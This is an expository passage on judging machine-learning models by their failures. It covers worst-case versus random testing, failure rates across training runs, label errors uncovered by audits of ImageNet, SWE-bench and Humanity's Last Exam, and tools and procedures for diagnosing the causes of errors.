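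For 11 networks, the largest error in mean pressure among 59 random devices was below 0.6%, and none of 1,000 random devices gave an error above 1%. The search found permitted devices with errors of 1.01% to 1.76%. With a 1% limit, these networks would have passed every random test but failed on the devices the search found.

Five other networks passed the Wilks test at a limit of 5%, with largest errors of 4.5% to 4.9%, but the search found errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. Random testing did provide some warning for these networks, since between 0.1% and 0.8% of the 1,000 random devices exceeded the limit. At least 95% of devices were within the limit, as the Wilks test had indicated. But when the researchers split the random devices into 16 groups of 59, these networks would have passed the test on some groups and failed it on others.

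The average error could also make looser tolerances look nearly harmless. When the team widened the tolerances on the settings from a quarter of their original size to twice that size, the average error on random devices rose by a factor of at most 1.75, while the searched error rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

The estimate of how often such large errors occur depends on how the devices were drawn. None of 1,000 random devices matched the one found by searching, so the researchers could say that at most 0.37% of devices drawn this way would. Factories don't produce devices by drawing settings evenly from a range, so the share among factory-made devices could be different. The largest error found is only a lower bound on the worst case, and some of the searches were still improving when they stopped.

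An upper bound would limit how far the true worst error could exceed the highest error found, but the researchers could not compute a useful one for the real tolerances. Their guaranteed bound was at least 600 million times the highest error they had found. When they made the tolerances 200 times tighter, the bound was at most 9% above the highest error they had found.

Which kind of test matters more depends on what determines the conditions the model will face. A customer who buys one optical device is stuck with its settings, so the worst permitted device is a reasonable concern. A hospital's scans arrive roughly as a random sample would, so the model's failure rate on them is usually more informative. If someone can choose inputs to make the model fail, a low failure rate on random samples offers little protection, and searching for failures is the better test.

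### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

Statisticians can estimate errors larger than any they have seen by fitting a curve to the largest observed errors and extending it. They usually use the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the tails of a wide range of distributions and can have a finite upper limit or none.

Roy and colleagues fitted a curve to the worst 1% of the 100,000 errors for each of four networks. Within the range of the data, the fits predicted the largest of the 100,000 errors to within about 6%. Beyond that range, two of the four were wrong. For a fluid-flow network, the fitted curve stopped at 21.6%, which implied that no device could have a larger error, but the search had already found one with an error of 26.2%. For a moving-lid network, the fitted limit was 2.06%, but the search had found an error of 2.54%.

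Rare failures may have a different cause from ordinary errors. Suppose the invented predictor also fails completely on one case in 5,000, perhaps because of a damaged sensor. A test set of 1,000 cases has an 82% chance of containing no such failure. If it contains none, a curve fitted to its 1,000 errors can't account for these failures, however well it fits those errors.

### Training runs that fail

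The same statistics apply when the training varies. Two training runs with the same data and method can produce quite different models, because the random seed affects the order of the examples, among other things. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied this for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model for a particular task. They call everything about the training except the random draw a "recipe". They surveyed 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and none of the published descriptions gave the share of training runs that fail.

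Researchers trained each of nine language models on four amounts of data to detect false answers to questions, and ran each of these 36 recipes 59 times. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

One recipe had a mean of 88%, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, several of them scoring near the level of guessing. Most of its runs scored about 97%, and almost none scored close to the mean. Of the 27 recipes in the study with a mean of at least 70%, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

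Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that states the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate. The table compares it with other ways of approving a recipe when the acceptable failure rate is 10%. For the last column, they approved recipes using 29 runs and checked them on the other 30.

| Rule for approval | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Approvals followed by more than 10% failures |
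|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 70% | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| At most 10% of observed runs fail | 19 | 12 | 9% |
| Recipe card | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

The second rule is a simple extrapolation that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. More recipes passed it after five runs than after 59, because a sample of five often contains no failed run, which makes its standard deviation too small.

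By the Wilks rule, 59 is the smallest number of runs without a failure that shows, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 5%. The study's verdicts use a looser standard, a failure rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. Under that standard, 22 runs without a failure are enough, since 0.9²² is just under 0.10, and a recipe with 59 runs can have two failures and still pass. One recipe with three failures did not pass, although it had failed in only 5% of its runs, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 11%. A verdict of "not established" doesn't mean that a recipe is bad, since a recipe whose true failure rate is 5% will pass only about 43% of the time with 59 runs.

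Showing the worst run would have been a poor substitute for counting the failures. A run that ends near chance looks the same whether it was the only failure in 59 runs or one of 12 failures, but those two recipes call for different decisions.

The bound also applies only to the data used to compute it. One small model, BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs on the question-answering data, so its failure rate there was at most 3.8% with 90% confidence. When the researchers trained it in nearly the same way to detect false statements in dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed.

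## Whether the fault lies in the model or in the test

The previous section's calculations treat every reference answer as correct. But some reference answers are wrong, ambiguous or incomplete, and some automatic graders reject good answers. All of these count as label errors here. A case scored as wrong is only an apparent failure until someone has checked whether the model or the label is at fault. People who object to showing the worst case often argue that it will turn out to be a label error, which is a serious objection when the model is good.

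### Why failures attract bad labels

Let b be the share of test cases with bad labels, and suppose the scoring marks the model wrong on all of them. Let f be the share of the other cases on which the model really fails. By Bayes' rule,

share of apparent failures with a bad label = b / (b + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to a test with 10,000 cases, of which 2% have bad labels.

| True failure rate (f) | Genuine failures | Bad labels | Share of apparent failures with a bad label |
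|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
| 5% | 490 | 200 | 29% |
| 2% | 196 | 200 | about half |
| 0.5% | 49 | 200 | 80% |

The 200 bad labels stay in the test however good the model is, while a better model makes fewer real errors. So the better the model, the less reason there is to trust its apparent worst case without checking it. The bad labels also lower the score. The model in the last row would score 97.5%, and even a perfect model would score only 98%.

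Ranking cases by the size of the error can make the problem worse, because a bad label can produce an enormous error. The invented predictor's largest error on 1,000 cases is typically 15%. If somebody enters a reference value that is ten times too large, even a perfect prediction will have an error of 90%, so that case will almost always rank as the worst. If one reference value in 1,000 contains such a slip, a test set of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one. Slips are probably rarer for surrogates, because a solver produces their reference answers instead of a person typing them, but a simulation that failed to converge could have the same effect.

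The formula assumes that a model never gets credit on a case with a bad label. But a model can give the same wrong answer as the label and be scored as correct, which matters in some of the audits below.

### The last mistakes on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image classification. Experts reviewed a set of 20,000 ImageNet test images and recorded more than one acceptable label for about a fifth of them. A classifier with 3 billion parameters still made 676 apparent mistakes on this set, which put its accuracy at 96.3%. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every one of these mistakes in *When does dough become a bagel?*

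In 221 of these cases, the classifier had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it before. Five reviewers each rated all 221, discussed every case on which they disagreed, and then voted. They decided that in 140 cases the classifier was right or the label was wrong. They also went through the other apparent mistakes and overturned some of the earlier experts' decisions. They removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44%, because the classifier's answer was correct or unclear or the label was faulty, and this raised the accuracy to 97.9%.

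Some of these decisions took research. The classifier had called one yellow car a taxi, although only its colour suggested that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model with the same licence plate design. The paper's title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which the classifier called "bagel" although its label was "dough".

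The remaining 378 were real mistakes. The reviewers rated 155 of them (about 41%) as "major", meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the classifier called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. An author who printed one of the original 676 apparent mistakes at random would therefore have shown readers an obvious blunder less than a quarter of the time.

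The proportions were similar in two smaller checks. On ImageNetV2, a second test set, the reviewers sampled 100 of the same classifier's apparent mistakes and found that 47 were correct or had problematic labels. They also reviewed 198 new answers from a more accurate classifier and found that 92 were correct or had problematic labels. Both classifiers are now out of date, but few audits since have examined a model's errors so completely.

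### Cleaning up older language tests

When models score about 95% on a language test, researchers tend to assume that the remaining errors are mostly due to bad labels, and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on fifteen older tests. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as an arithmetic problem that mentioned ten stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They call the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks.

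The table shows what share of the models' errors on the original tests came from bad questions or labels, averaged over 24 models from January 2025 or earlier. It leaves out a test of questions about images because there was no single original answer to compare with.

| Kind of test | Share of errors caused by the test |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic (three tests) | 89% to 93% |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic problems | 77% |
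| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 48% |
| High-school mathematics | 5% |
| Computer-generated logic puzzles (three tests) | 0% to 24% |
| Checking statements against a table | 75% |
| Reading comprehension (three tests) | 77% to 91% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% |

Bad questions caused more than half of the apparent errors in eight of the fourteen comparisons. This is roughly what the formula predicts. On the simple arithmetic tests, the models made almost no genuine mistakes, so the few bad questions accounted for nearly all their apparent failures. On high-school mathematics, only 2 of 270 questions were bad and the models made about 20 genuine mistakes each, so nearly all the failures were real. The reading tests had by far the most bad questions, with 193 of 750 removed.

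The cleaned tests also showed that the usual assumption was too generous to the models. Nearly every model still failed on nearly every test apart from the simplest arithmetic. Most of them, for instance, answered wrongly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee in a question about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". Bad labels had hidden these failures because people could attribute any error they noticed to noise in the test.

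GSM8K also shows how far off the formula can be in assuming that every bad question produces an apparent failure. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions among 300, but cleaning the test removed only about five errors per model, so on average a model got credit on about 22 of the 27. Perhaps the models' answers matched the author's reading of an ambiguous question, or the answers were in their training data. The 2% in the earlier example should therefore be the share of cases on which a bad label turns a good answer into a failure.

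### Coding tests that reject working code

In tests of programming ability, the "label" is usually a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Before release, three software engineers reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

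OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they found. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

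These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. An author who picked one of the 138 problems at random as an example of what o3 couldn't do would more likely have shown a faulty test than a weakness in the model. But the audit doesn't give the share of o3's failed attempts that were on faulty problems, since o3 may have failed some problems every time and others only occasionally.

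OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

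An AI company has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. But OpenAI published specific examples that outsiders can check, and both audits also found problems that had made models look better than they were. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of these problems, the model's written reasoning included details from the real software's release notes, which suggests that it had seen them in training.

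Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the sound ones.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. The organisers kept a question only if leading models failed to answer it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). This makes the test hard, but it also favours questions with wrong reference answers, since a model that gives the right answer to one of those is marked wrong.

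Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers, and that models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. All 50 faulty questions pass the filter, along with only 190 of the 950 sound ones. The filter alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. Filtering with better models would raise it further, unless reviewers caught the errors. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had limited scope to do so, because they did not have to check a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

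FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, later checked the chemistry and biology questions using AI analysis and human review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse estimated about 29% of the questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. For example, the reference answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed and that it is probably not a gas.

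In response, Phan and colleagues did their own review of questions on biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure for the whole public set was 15.4%. The 18% rose to 25% if they counted every question on which even one reviewer disagreed, so much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's could come from how many experts must disagree before an answer is rejected. None of these figures is strictly an error rate, because a competent expert can be in the minority, as Bowman's example of the careful annotator showed.

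The most extensive revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, including its Qwen team, which builds language models. Outside experts checked every question, the researchers compared the reference answers with repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The researchers labelled the remaining 689 uncertain because they couldn't establish whether those questions were valid.

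It would be wrong to conclude that nearly three quarters of the original questions were broken, because many revisions corrected only the explanation that came with an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. An uncertain question may also be sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most questions that failed the first check ended up uncertain rather than proven wrong.

The revised version raised most models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. On text questions where the question or the reference answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on these and from 33% to 43% overall. Part of the jump on the revised questions comes from how the researchers found them, because one sign they looked for was a mismatch between a model's answer and the reference answer. They also used models to help propose corrections, so some of the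 new answers may lean towards typical model answers. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

All seven models with published results did better on the corrected questions than on the revised test as a whole. One would expect this if some of the corrected questions had never been especially hard and had entered the test only because their reference answers were wrong.

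Yet most of the models' failures remained after the corrections. GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from about 67% to 57%. Roughly 15% of its apparent failures disappeared, compared with 44% for the ImageNet classifier. The drop was smaller even though Humanity's Last Exam almost certainly had a higher share of bad labels than ImageNet, because GPT-5.2 also failed most of the sound questions. As models improve on the original version of the exam, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from its faulty questions.

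Zhai and colleagues also found that models were somewhat less confident when a question was faulty. After experts repaired the wording, stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Low confidence could therefore help reviewers decide which questions to check first, but the difference is too small to identify a faulty question on its own.

### How failures exposed the bad labels

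These audits support one of the main objections to the worst-case rule, since unchecked failures made the models look worse than they were, but they also give a good reason to look at failures. The engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified before its release let through at least 82 faulty problems, and reviewers found the faults only after a strong model kept failing on them. The same happened with the ImageNet labels, though experts had already reviewed them once. If reviewers had looked only at typical cases, which the model gets right, they would have had no reason to question the labels.

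Examining a model's failures can also reveal faults elsewhere in the data. For each of the ImageNet classifier's mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the most similar training images. This led them back to a known fault, that 797 of the 50,000 test images also appear in the training set. They noticed that all 797 have a different label there. Many show similar breeds of dog, or scenes that could reasonably have several labels. A model that had memorised the training labels for these images would get all of them wrong under the usual scoring.

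An author can use failures this way without printing one in a paper, by inspecting the largest errors privately, repairing the test set and then showing readers typical cases. But readers can't know whether the author did this unless the paper reports the result.

### The successes nobody checked

If researchers re-check only the cases that a model got wrong, its score can go up but never down. Suppose a model appears to fail 40 of 1,000 cases, and a review finds that 20 of those were label errors. Its measured failure rate falls from 4% to 2%. But if 10 of the 960 apparent successes are wrong answers that match wrong labels, the true failure rate is 3%, and the review has turned an overestimate into an underestimate.

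Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They never reviewed an image if all the models they examined agreed with its label, even though the label might have been wrong. Vendrow and colleagues reduced the problem by using many models and inspecting any question that at least one of them failed. Once they had corrected an answer, any model that had matched the old one lost credit. They still couldn't catch a bad question if every model agreed with the reference answer, which can easily happen when models learn from similar data.

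Coding tests can also produce false successes in other ways. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all its tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. A review of failures alone would have missed both problems.

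Checking a random sample of the successes as well would remedy this. Ruling out a rate of false successes above 1% takes 299 clean cases, as it does for failures. That is a lot of work for a test like SWE-Bench Pro, where five engineers reviewed each flagged task, but manageable for photographs or short questions. A smaller sample would still show whether false successes are common.

Selective re-checking can also give one model an unfair advantage. The second classifier's accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.6% after the ImageNet reviewers looked at its new answers. An author who reviewed only a favoured model's failures could raise its score by half a percentage point without improving the model.

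### Checking a worst case without choosing it

An author who shows the largest error should first check the reference answer. If 80% of apparent failures have bad labels, as in the last row of the first table, the author will check five cases on average to find a genuine one.

Letting an author reject a case as a label error weakens the argument that a worst-case rule leaves nothing to pick. The author has some discretion again and may be tempted to reject embarrassing cases. Many of these decisions are also debatable. The ImageNet reviewers removed unclear cases along with clearly correct ones, and they could see the classifier's answer and its confidence while they judged.

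SWE-Bench Pro's engineers used a safer order: they formed their own opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automatic analysis. For a figure in a paper, someone outside the team could do the same without knowing which answer came from the model. The author could then publish every rejected case with the reason for rejecting it, so that readers who disagree with the reviewers can look at the evidence. A caption might read: "Largest confirmed error among 1,000 cases. Reviewers rejected two larger apparent errors because of faulty reference values; both are in the appendix."

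Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a similar standard for rankings of coding models: no leaderboard "without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaned subset if there is one. Giving both scores shows readers how much the result depends on which cases were rejected. For an individual test set, an author could also report how many apparent failures were genuine, how many were label errors and how many remained unclear. Keeping the unclear cases separate matters most for difficult tests, where experts may never agree on whether the model or the label was wrong.

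## Whether one failure reveals a cause

Suppose a reviewer has checked the reference answer and confirmed that the model's largest error is real. In ordinary software, one such failure is often enough to find the fault, because a programmer can rerun the program on the same input and trace the problem to a line of code. A learned predictor's error can't be traced to a line of code, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of values set during training. A scan that it gets wrong may also differ in dozens of ways from the scans it gets right. For example, the patient may have moved, the tumour may be small and the scanner may be old. One failure suggests possible causes, but it doesn't show which is right or how many other failures share it.

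### Counting the causes

Error analysis is the standard way to find out what causes a model's errors. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for people who build AI applications, Ng (2022) recommends collecting about 100 cases that the model got wrong, examining each one and recording its likely causes in a spreadsheet. The reviewer can add new causes along the way and assign several to one case. For images, at a minute each, this takes less than two hours.

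Ng calls the share of failures with a given cause a "ceiling" on the benefit of fixing it. In his example, a cat detector is 90% accurate, and someone proposes a month of work to stop it from mistaking dogs for cats. The work can raise accuracy to at most 90.5% if dogs account for 5% of the errors, and to at most 95% if they account for half.

In an invented example, a tumour-detection model fails on 500 of 10,000 test scans, an error rate of 5%. Someone on the team reviews 100 of these failures, drawn at random, and records the main cause of each. The fourth column gives the team's guess at how much of each problem a fix would remove.

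| Main cause | Failures among the 100 | Largest possible fall in the error rate | Share a fix would remove | Likely fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient moved | 38 | 1.9 points | Half | 0.95 points |
| Very small tumour | 27 | 1.35 points | A fifth | 0.27 points |
| Older scanner | 18 | 0.9 points | Nine tenths | 0.81 points |
| Wrong reference answer | 9 | 0.45 points | All | 0.45 points |
| Metal implant | 1 | 0.05 points | All | 0.05 points |
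| No cause found | 7 | | | |

If the scanner problem would take a week to fix and the movement problem six months, the team should probably start with the scanner. Ng points out that there is no formula for this choice, because it depends on how much progress the team expects and how much work each fix needs.

Now suppose that metal implants, which cause about 5 of the 500 failures, produce the model's largest errors. The five largest errors are then all on implant scans. Someone who read only those five would conclude that implants were the model's main problem, but fixing the implant errors would lower the error rate only from 5% to 4.95%. That might still be worth doing for patients with implants. A single failure drawn at random would have come from the most common cause 38% of the time.

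Small samples of failures are unreliable too. Ng considers 10 errors very few, says that 20 give a rough sense of the main causes, and recommends about 100. Larger samples give more precise estimates. If 38 of 100 failures have one cause, its true share is probably between 28% and 48%. If 4 of 10 do, the range is 12% to 74%. More accurate models need larger test sets, because finding 100 failures takes about 2,000 cases at an error rate of 5% and about 10,000 at 1%.

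Ng also warns that error analysis helps less on tasks that people can't do well themselves, because they can't easily see why the model went wrong. This seriously limits its use for physics surrogates, whose users can't judge a predicted flow field by eye as they would a photograph.

### Shared features that are not causes

A spreadsheet of failures has no successes to compare them with. In the example, about 90 of the 500 failures came from older scanners. If those scanners produced 1,800 of the 10,000 scans, the model failed on 5% of their scans, the same rate as on the rest. If they produced only 600, the model failed on 15% of their scans and 4.4% of the rest.

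This gap is common in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests how reliably current language models do simple tasks such as counting, sorts the models' failures by type. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers hadn't labelled the correct answers the same way, so they couldn't tell whether the models hedged more often when they were wrong.

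Even a real difference in failure rates can have another explanation. The older scanners, for example, might belong to a hospital with sicker patients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), who presented *Manifold*, a tool developed at Uber for comparing models and studying their errors, note that a feature that sets the failures apart need not have caused them. Their procedure therefore ends with a separate step in which the developer uses the finding to change the model and then tests it again. For the scanners, a more direct test would be to scan the same patients on both machines.

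Choosing the most striking pattern also exaggerates it, because some of its apparent strength will be luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this with a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test cases into two parts. On the first part, it compares the error rates of cases with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no labels at random and repeats the comparison to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. Properties whose differences stand out from chance must also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the second part.

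The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which had to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup and others needed three. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. The difference was 67 percentage points on the first part of the data and 48 on the second.

In one failure, the model should have returned a renewal code, which takes three lookups to find, but it returned a vendor's name, which takes only one. This case alone suggests the right cause, that the model stopped too early. The researchers caution that it doesn't reveal the model's internal reasoning. They also needed the other questions to show that long chains of lookups were a general problem.

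One analysis of LongBench v2, a public test with long documents, found that 20 of 34 properties were associated with a difference of at least 10 points in the first part of the data. Only one of these differences could be distinguished from chance, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second part. Someone who hadn't checked the second part could have reported a striking but probably much exaggerated pattern.

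The procedure also misses real causes. In simulations with the same numbers of cases, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was between 36 and 47 points, depending on the test. An audit of 100 or 200 cases can therefore confirm a cause with a large effect, but failing to confirm one with a smaller effect is only weak evidence against it.

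### Tools that group failures automatically

Reading failures takes time, and people may not think of the right causes to look for. Slice discovery automates part of the work. A neural network first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of cases that have similar embeddings and high error rates. A person or a language model then describes what each group has in common, for example "stop signs in the snow".

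Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether these descriptions are true in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then used two leading tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made groups of misclassified photographs drawn at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, seeing up to 20 photographs from each, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

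The researchers then searched for other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
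| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random failures was statistically significant. The tools can help, but about half the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' groups.

A description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct, which is the most important result for interpreting a worst case. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out an unrepresentative set of failures from a group that the model handles normally. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of all photographs, and also in 30% of 200 photographs of broccoli in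 a bowl. That gives 60 failures with bowls, enough for a tool that looks for similar failures to fill a group with them. People who see the group will blame the bowls, even though the bowls don't affect the failure rate.

Any description of a single worst case fits that case, so the fit is no evidence that the description identifies the cause. The study did not test what people conclude from one failure, but people shown only one would probably do worse than the students who saw a set of random failures.

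Newer tools try to produce better descriptions. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, criticise methods that form groups first and describe them afterwards, because these methods have produced descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Their tool reverses the order. A language model that can process images proposes features that might matter, including the background and lighting, and then labels every image by those features. The tool then searches for combinations of labels on which accuracy is low.

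This makes the groups easier to understand, but the tool keeps groups with as few as ten images, which can score badly by chance. Even if a model is 80% accurate everywhere, about 3% of ten-image groups will score 50% or lower, so each group needs a check on new images before anyone treats it as a weakness.

Another approach asks a person to confirm whether errors belong to the same pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on errors in detecting toxic comments, using a program to choose which errors to show the person. For several patterns, the best methods needed labels for only 2% to 10% of the cases to identify the rest with competitive accuracy.

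Language models now also describe other language models' failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures using both the question and the model's wrong answer, so the groups reflect how the model failed as well as the topic. For failures at the edge of a group, it finds the most similar question that the model got right, and a language model contrasts the two cases to describe the weakness. This provides some of the comparison with successes that a list of failures lacks.

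*TRUE* (2026) goes further by testing the proposed causes. A language model compares failed reasoning with reference solutions, finds where they diverge and suggests what went wrong. The researchers then add the suspected difficulty to problems the model solved and remove it from problems it failed. If the model now fails the first group and solves the second, that is much better evidence of a cause than a feature the failures share.

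An automatic label still depends on the system that assigns it. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted the failures of 12 language models on reasoning problems in eleven languages. "Compositional Collapse" was the most common category in every model, but the paper argues that this result comes mostly from how the classifier sorted the failures rather than from the models themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* had a related problem because the AI judge that labelled the failures was also one of the models under test. The researchers had a second judge cross-check the labels and described the resulting percentages as approximate.

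### Mapping the errors of physics surrogates

Researchers who build surrogates can run a simulation under almost any conditions, so they can map where errors occur instead of guessing from a few failures. An early example came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists use lasers to compress capsules of fusion fuel. In *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a surrogate that predicted X-ray images of the implosion and 15 other quantities from five settings. They had 8 million held-out simulations.

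Their tool treats error as the height of a landscape over the five settings. It links each simulation to others with similar settings, then repeatedly steps to the neighbour where error rises most steeply until it reaches a peak. It then merges minor peaks into larger ones to produce a short list of regions where the surrogate predicts poorly.

The surrogate worked in two stages, first predicting a compressed description of the result and then expanding it into images. The map of first-stage errors had several unusual peaks. The images at these peaks had fine patterns around a bright centre, and the team wondered whether the surrogate needed more training data or just longer training. They doubled the training time and the peaks disappeared, which surprised them because the average loss had levelled off long before the original training ended.

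Raising the number of training simulations from 100,000 to a million removed one fault, in which the surrogate was always somewhat inconsistent for certain settings. But it made the most extreme errors worse until the team also trained the surrogate for longer.

A worst case from one of the peaks could have prompted the same questions, but only retraining could answer them. The physicists also noticed that the hazy "cloud" in some of the difficult images might come from the simulator or how it drew images, rather than from real physics. The evidence is mostly plots interpreted by the people who built the tool, so it shows that such a map can be useful, but not how much better it is than reading individual failures.

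Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, carried out a broader test. Neural operators are networks that map one function to another, such as the forces on a material to its shape. Shikhman trained three designs on five families of equations, 50 times each, for a total of 750 models. Each model then faced conditions outside its training, such as a finer grid or a longer forecast. The main measure was

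degradation = largest error under the changed condition / error on the ordinary test set

The table gives averages over 50 models for some of the changes that caused the most trouble.

| Equation and changed condition | Fourier neural operator | DeepONet | Convolutional neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, finer grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, slightly altered inputs | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
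| Black–Scholes (option prices), new type of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves), stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), longer forecast | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The Fourier neural operator had the lowest ordinary test error on all five equations, but its error often grew the most when conditions changed. Because each test changed one kind of condition at a time, the results also help locate the cause. All three designs did poorly on longer fluid forecasts, which suggests a general problem with feeding a model's predictions back into it. On the Poisson equation, sensitivity to a finer grid was largely specific to one design. The ordinary test set contained none of these conditions, so neither its average nor its worst case could have revealed the difference.

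However, dividing by the ordinary error favours models that were inaccurate to begin with. The ratio ranks the convolutional network as most robust on the Poisson equation and DeepONet as most robust on Black–Scholes, although each had the worst ordinary error on that equation. A model whose error rises from 0.1% to 1.8% has a degradation of 18 and may still be far more accurate than one whose error rises from 5% to 5.5%. Anyone choosing between models therefore needs the errors as well as the ratios. Shikhman did not fully tune each design and does not present the results as a ranking of architectures.

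### Error audits in medicine

In medicine, people study a system's failures to decide whether it is safe to keep using, as well as to improve it. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a procedure engineers use to anticipate failures. They distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to fail under particular conditions. They also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it for a bad reason, such as diagnosing skin cancer from a surgeon's pen marks.

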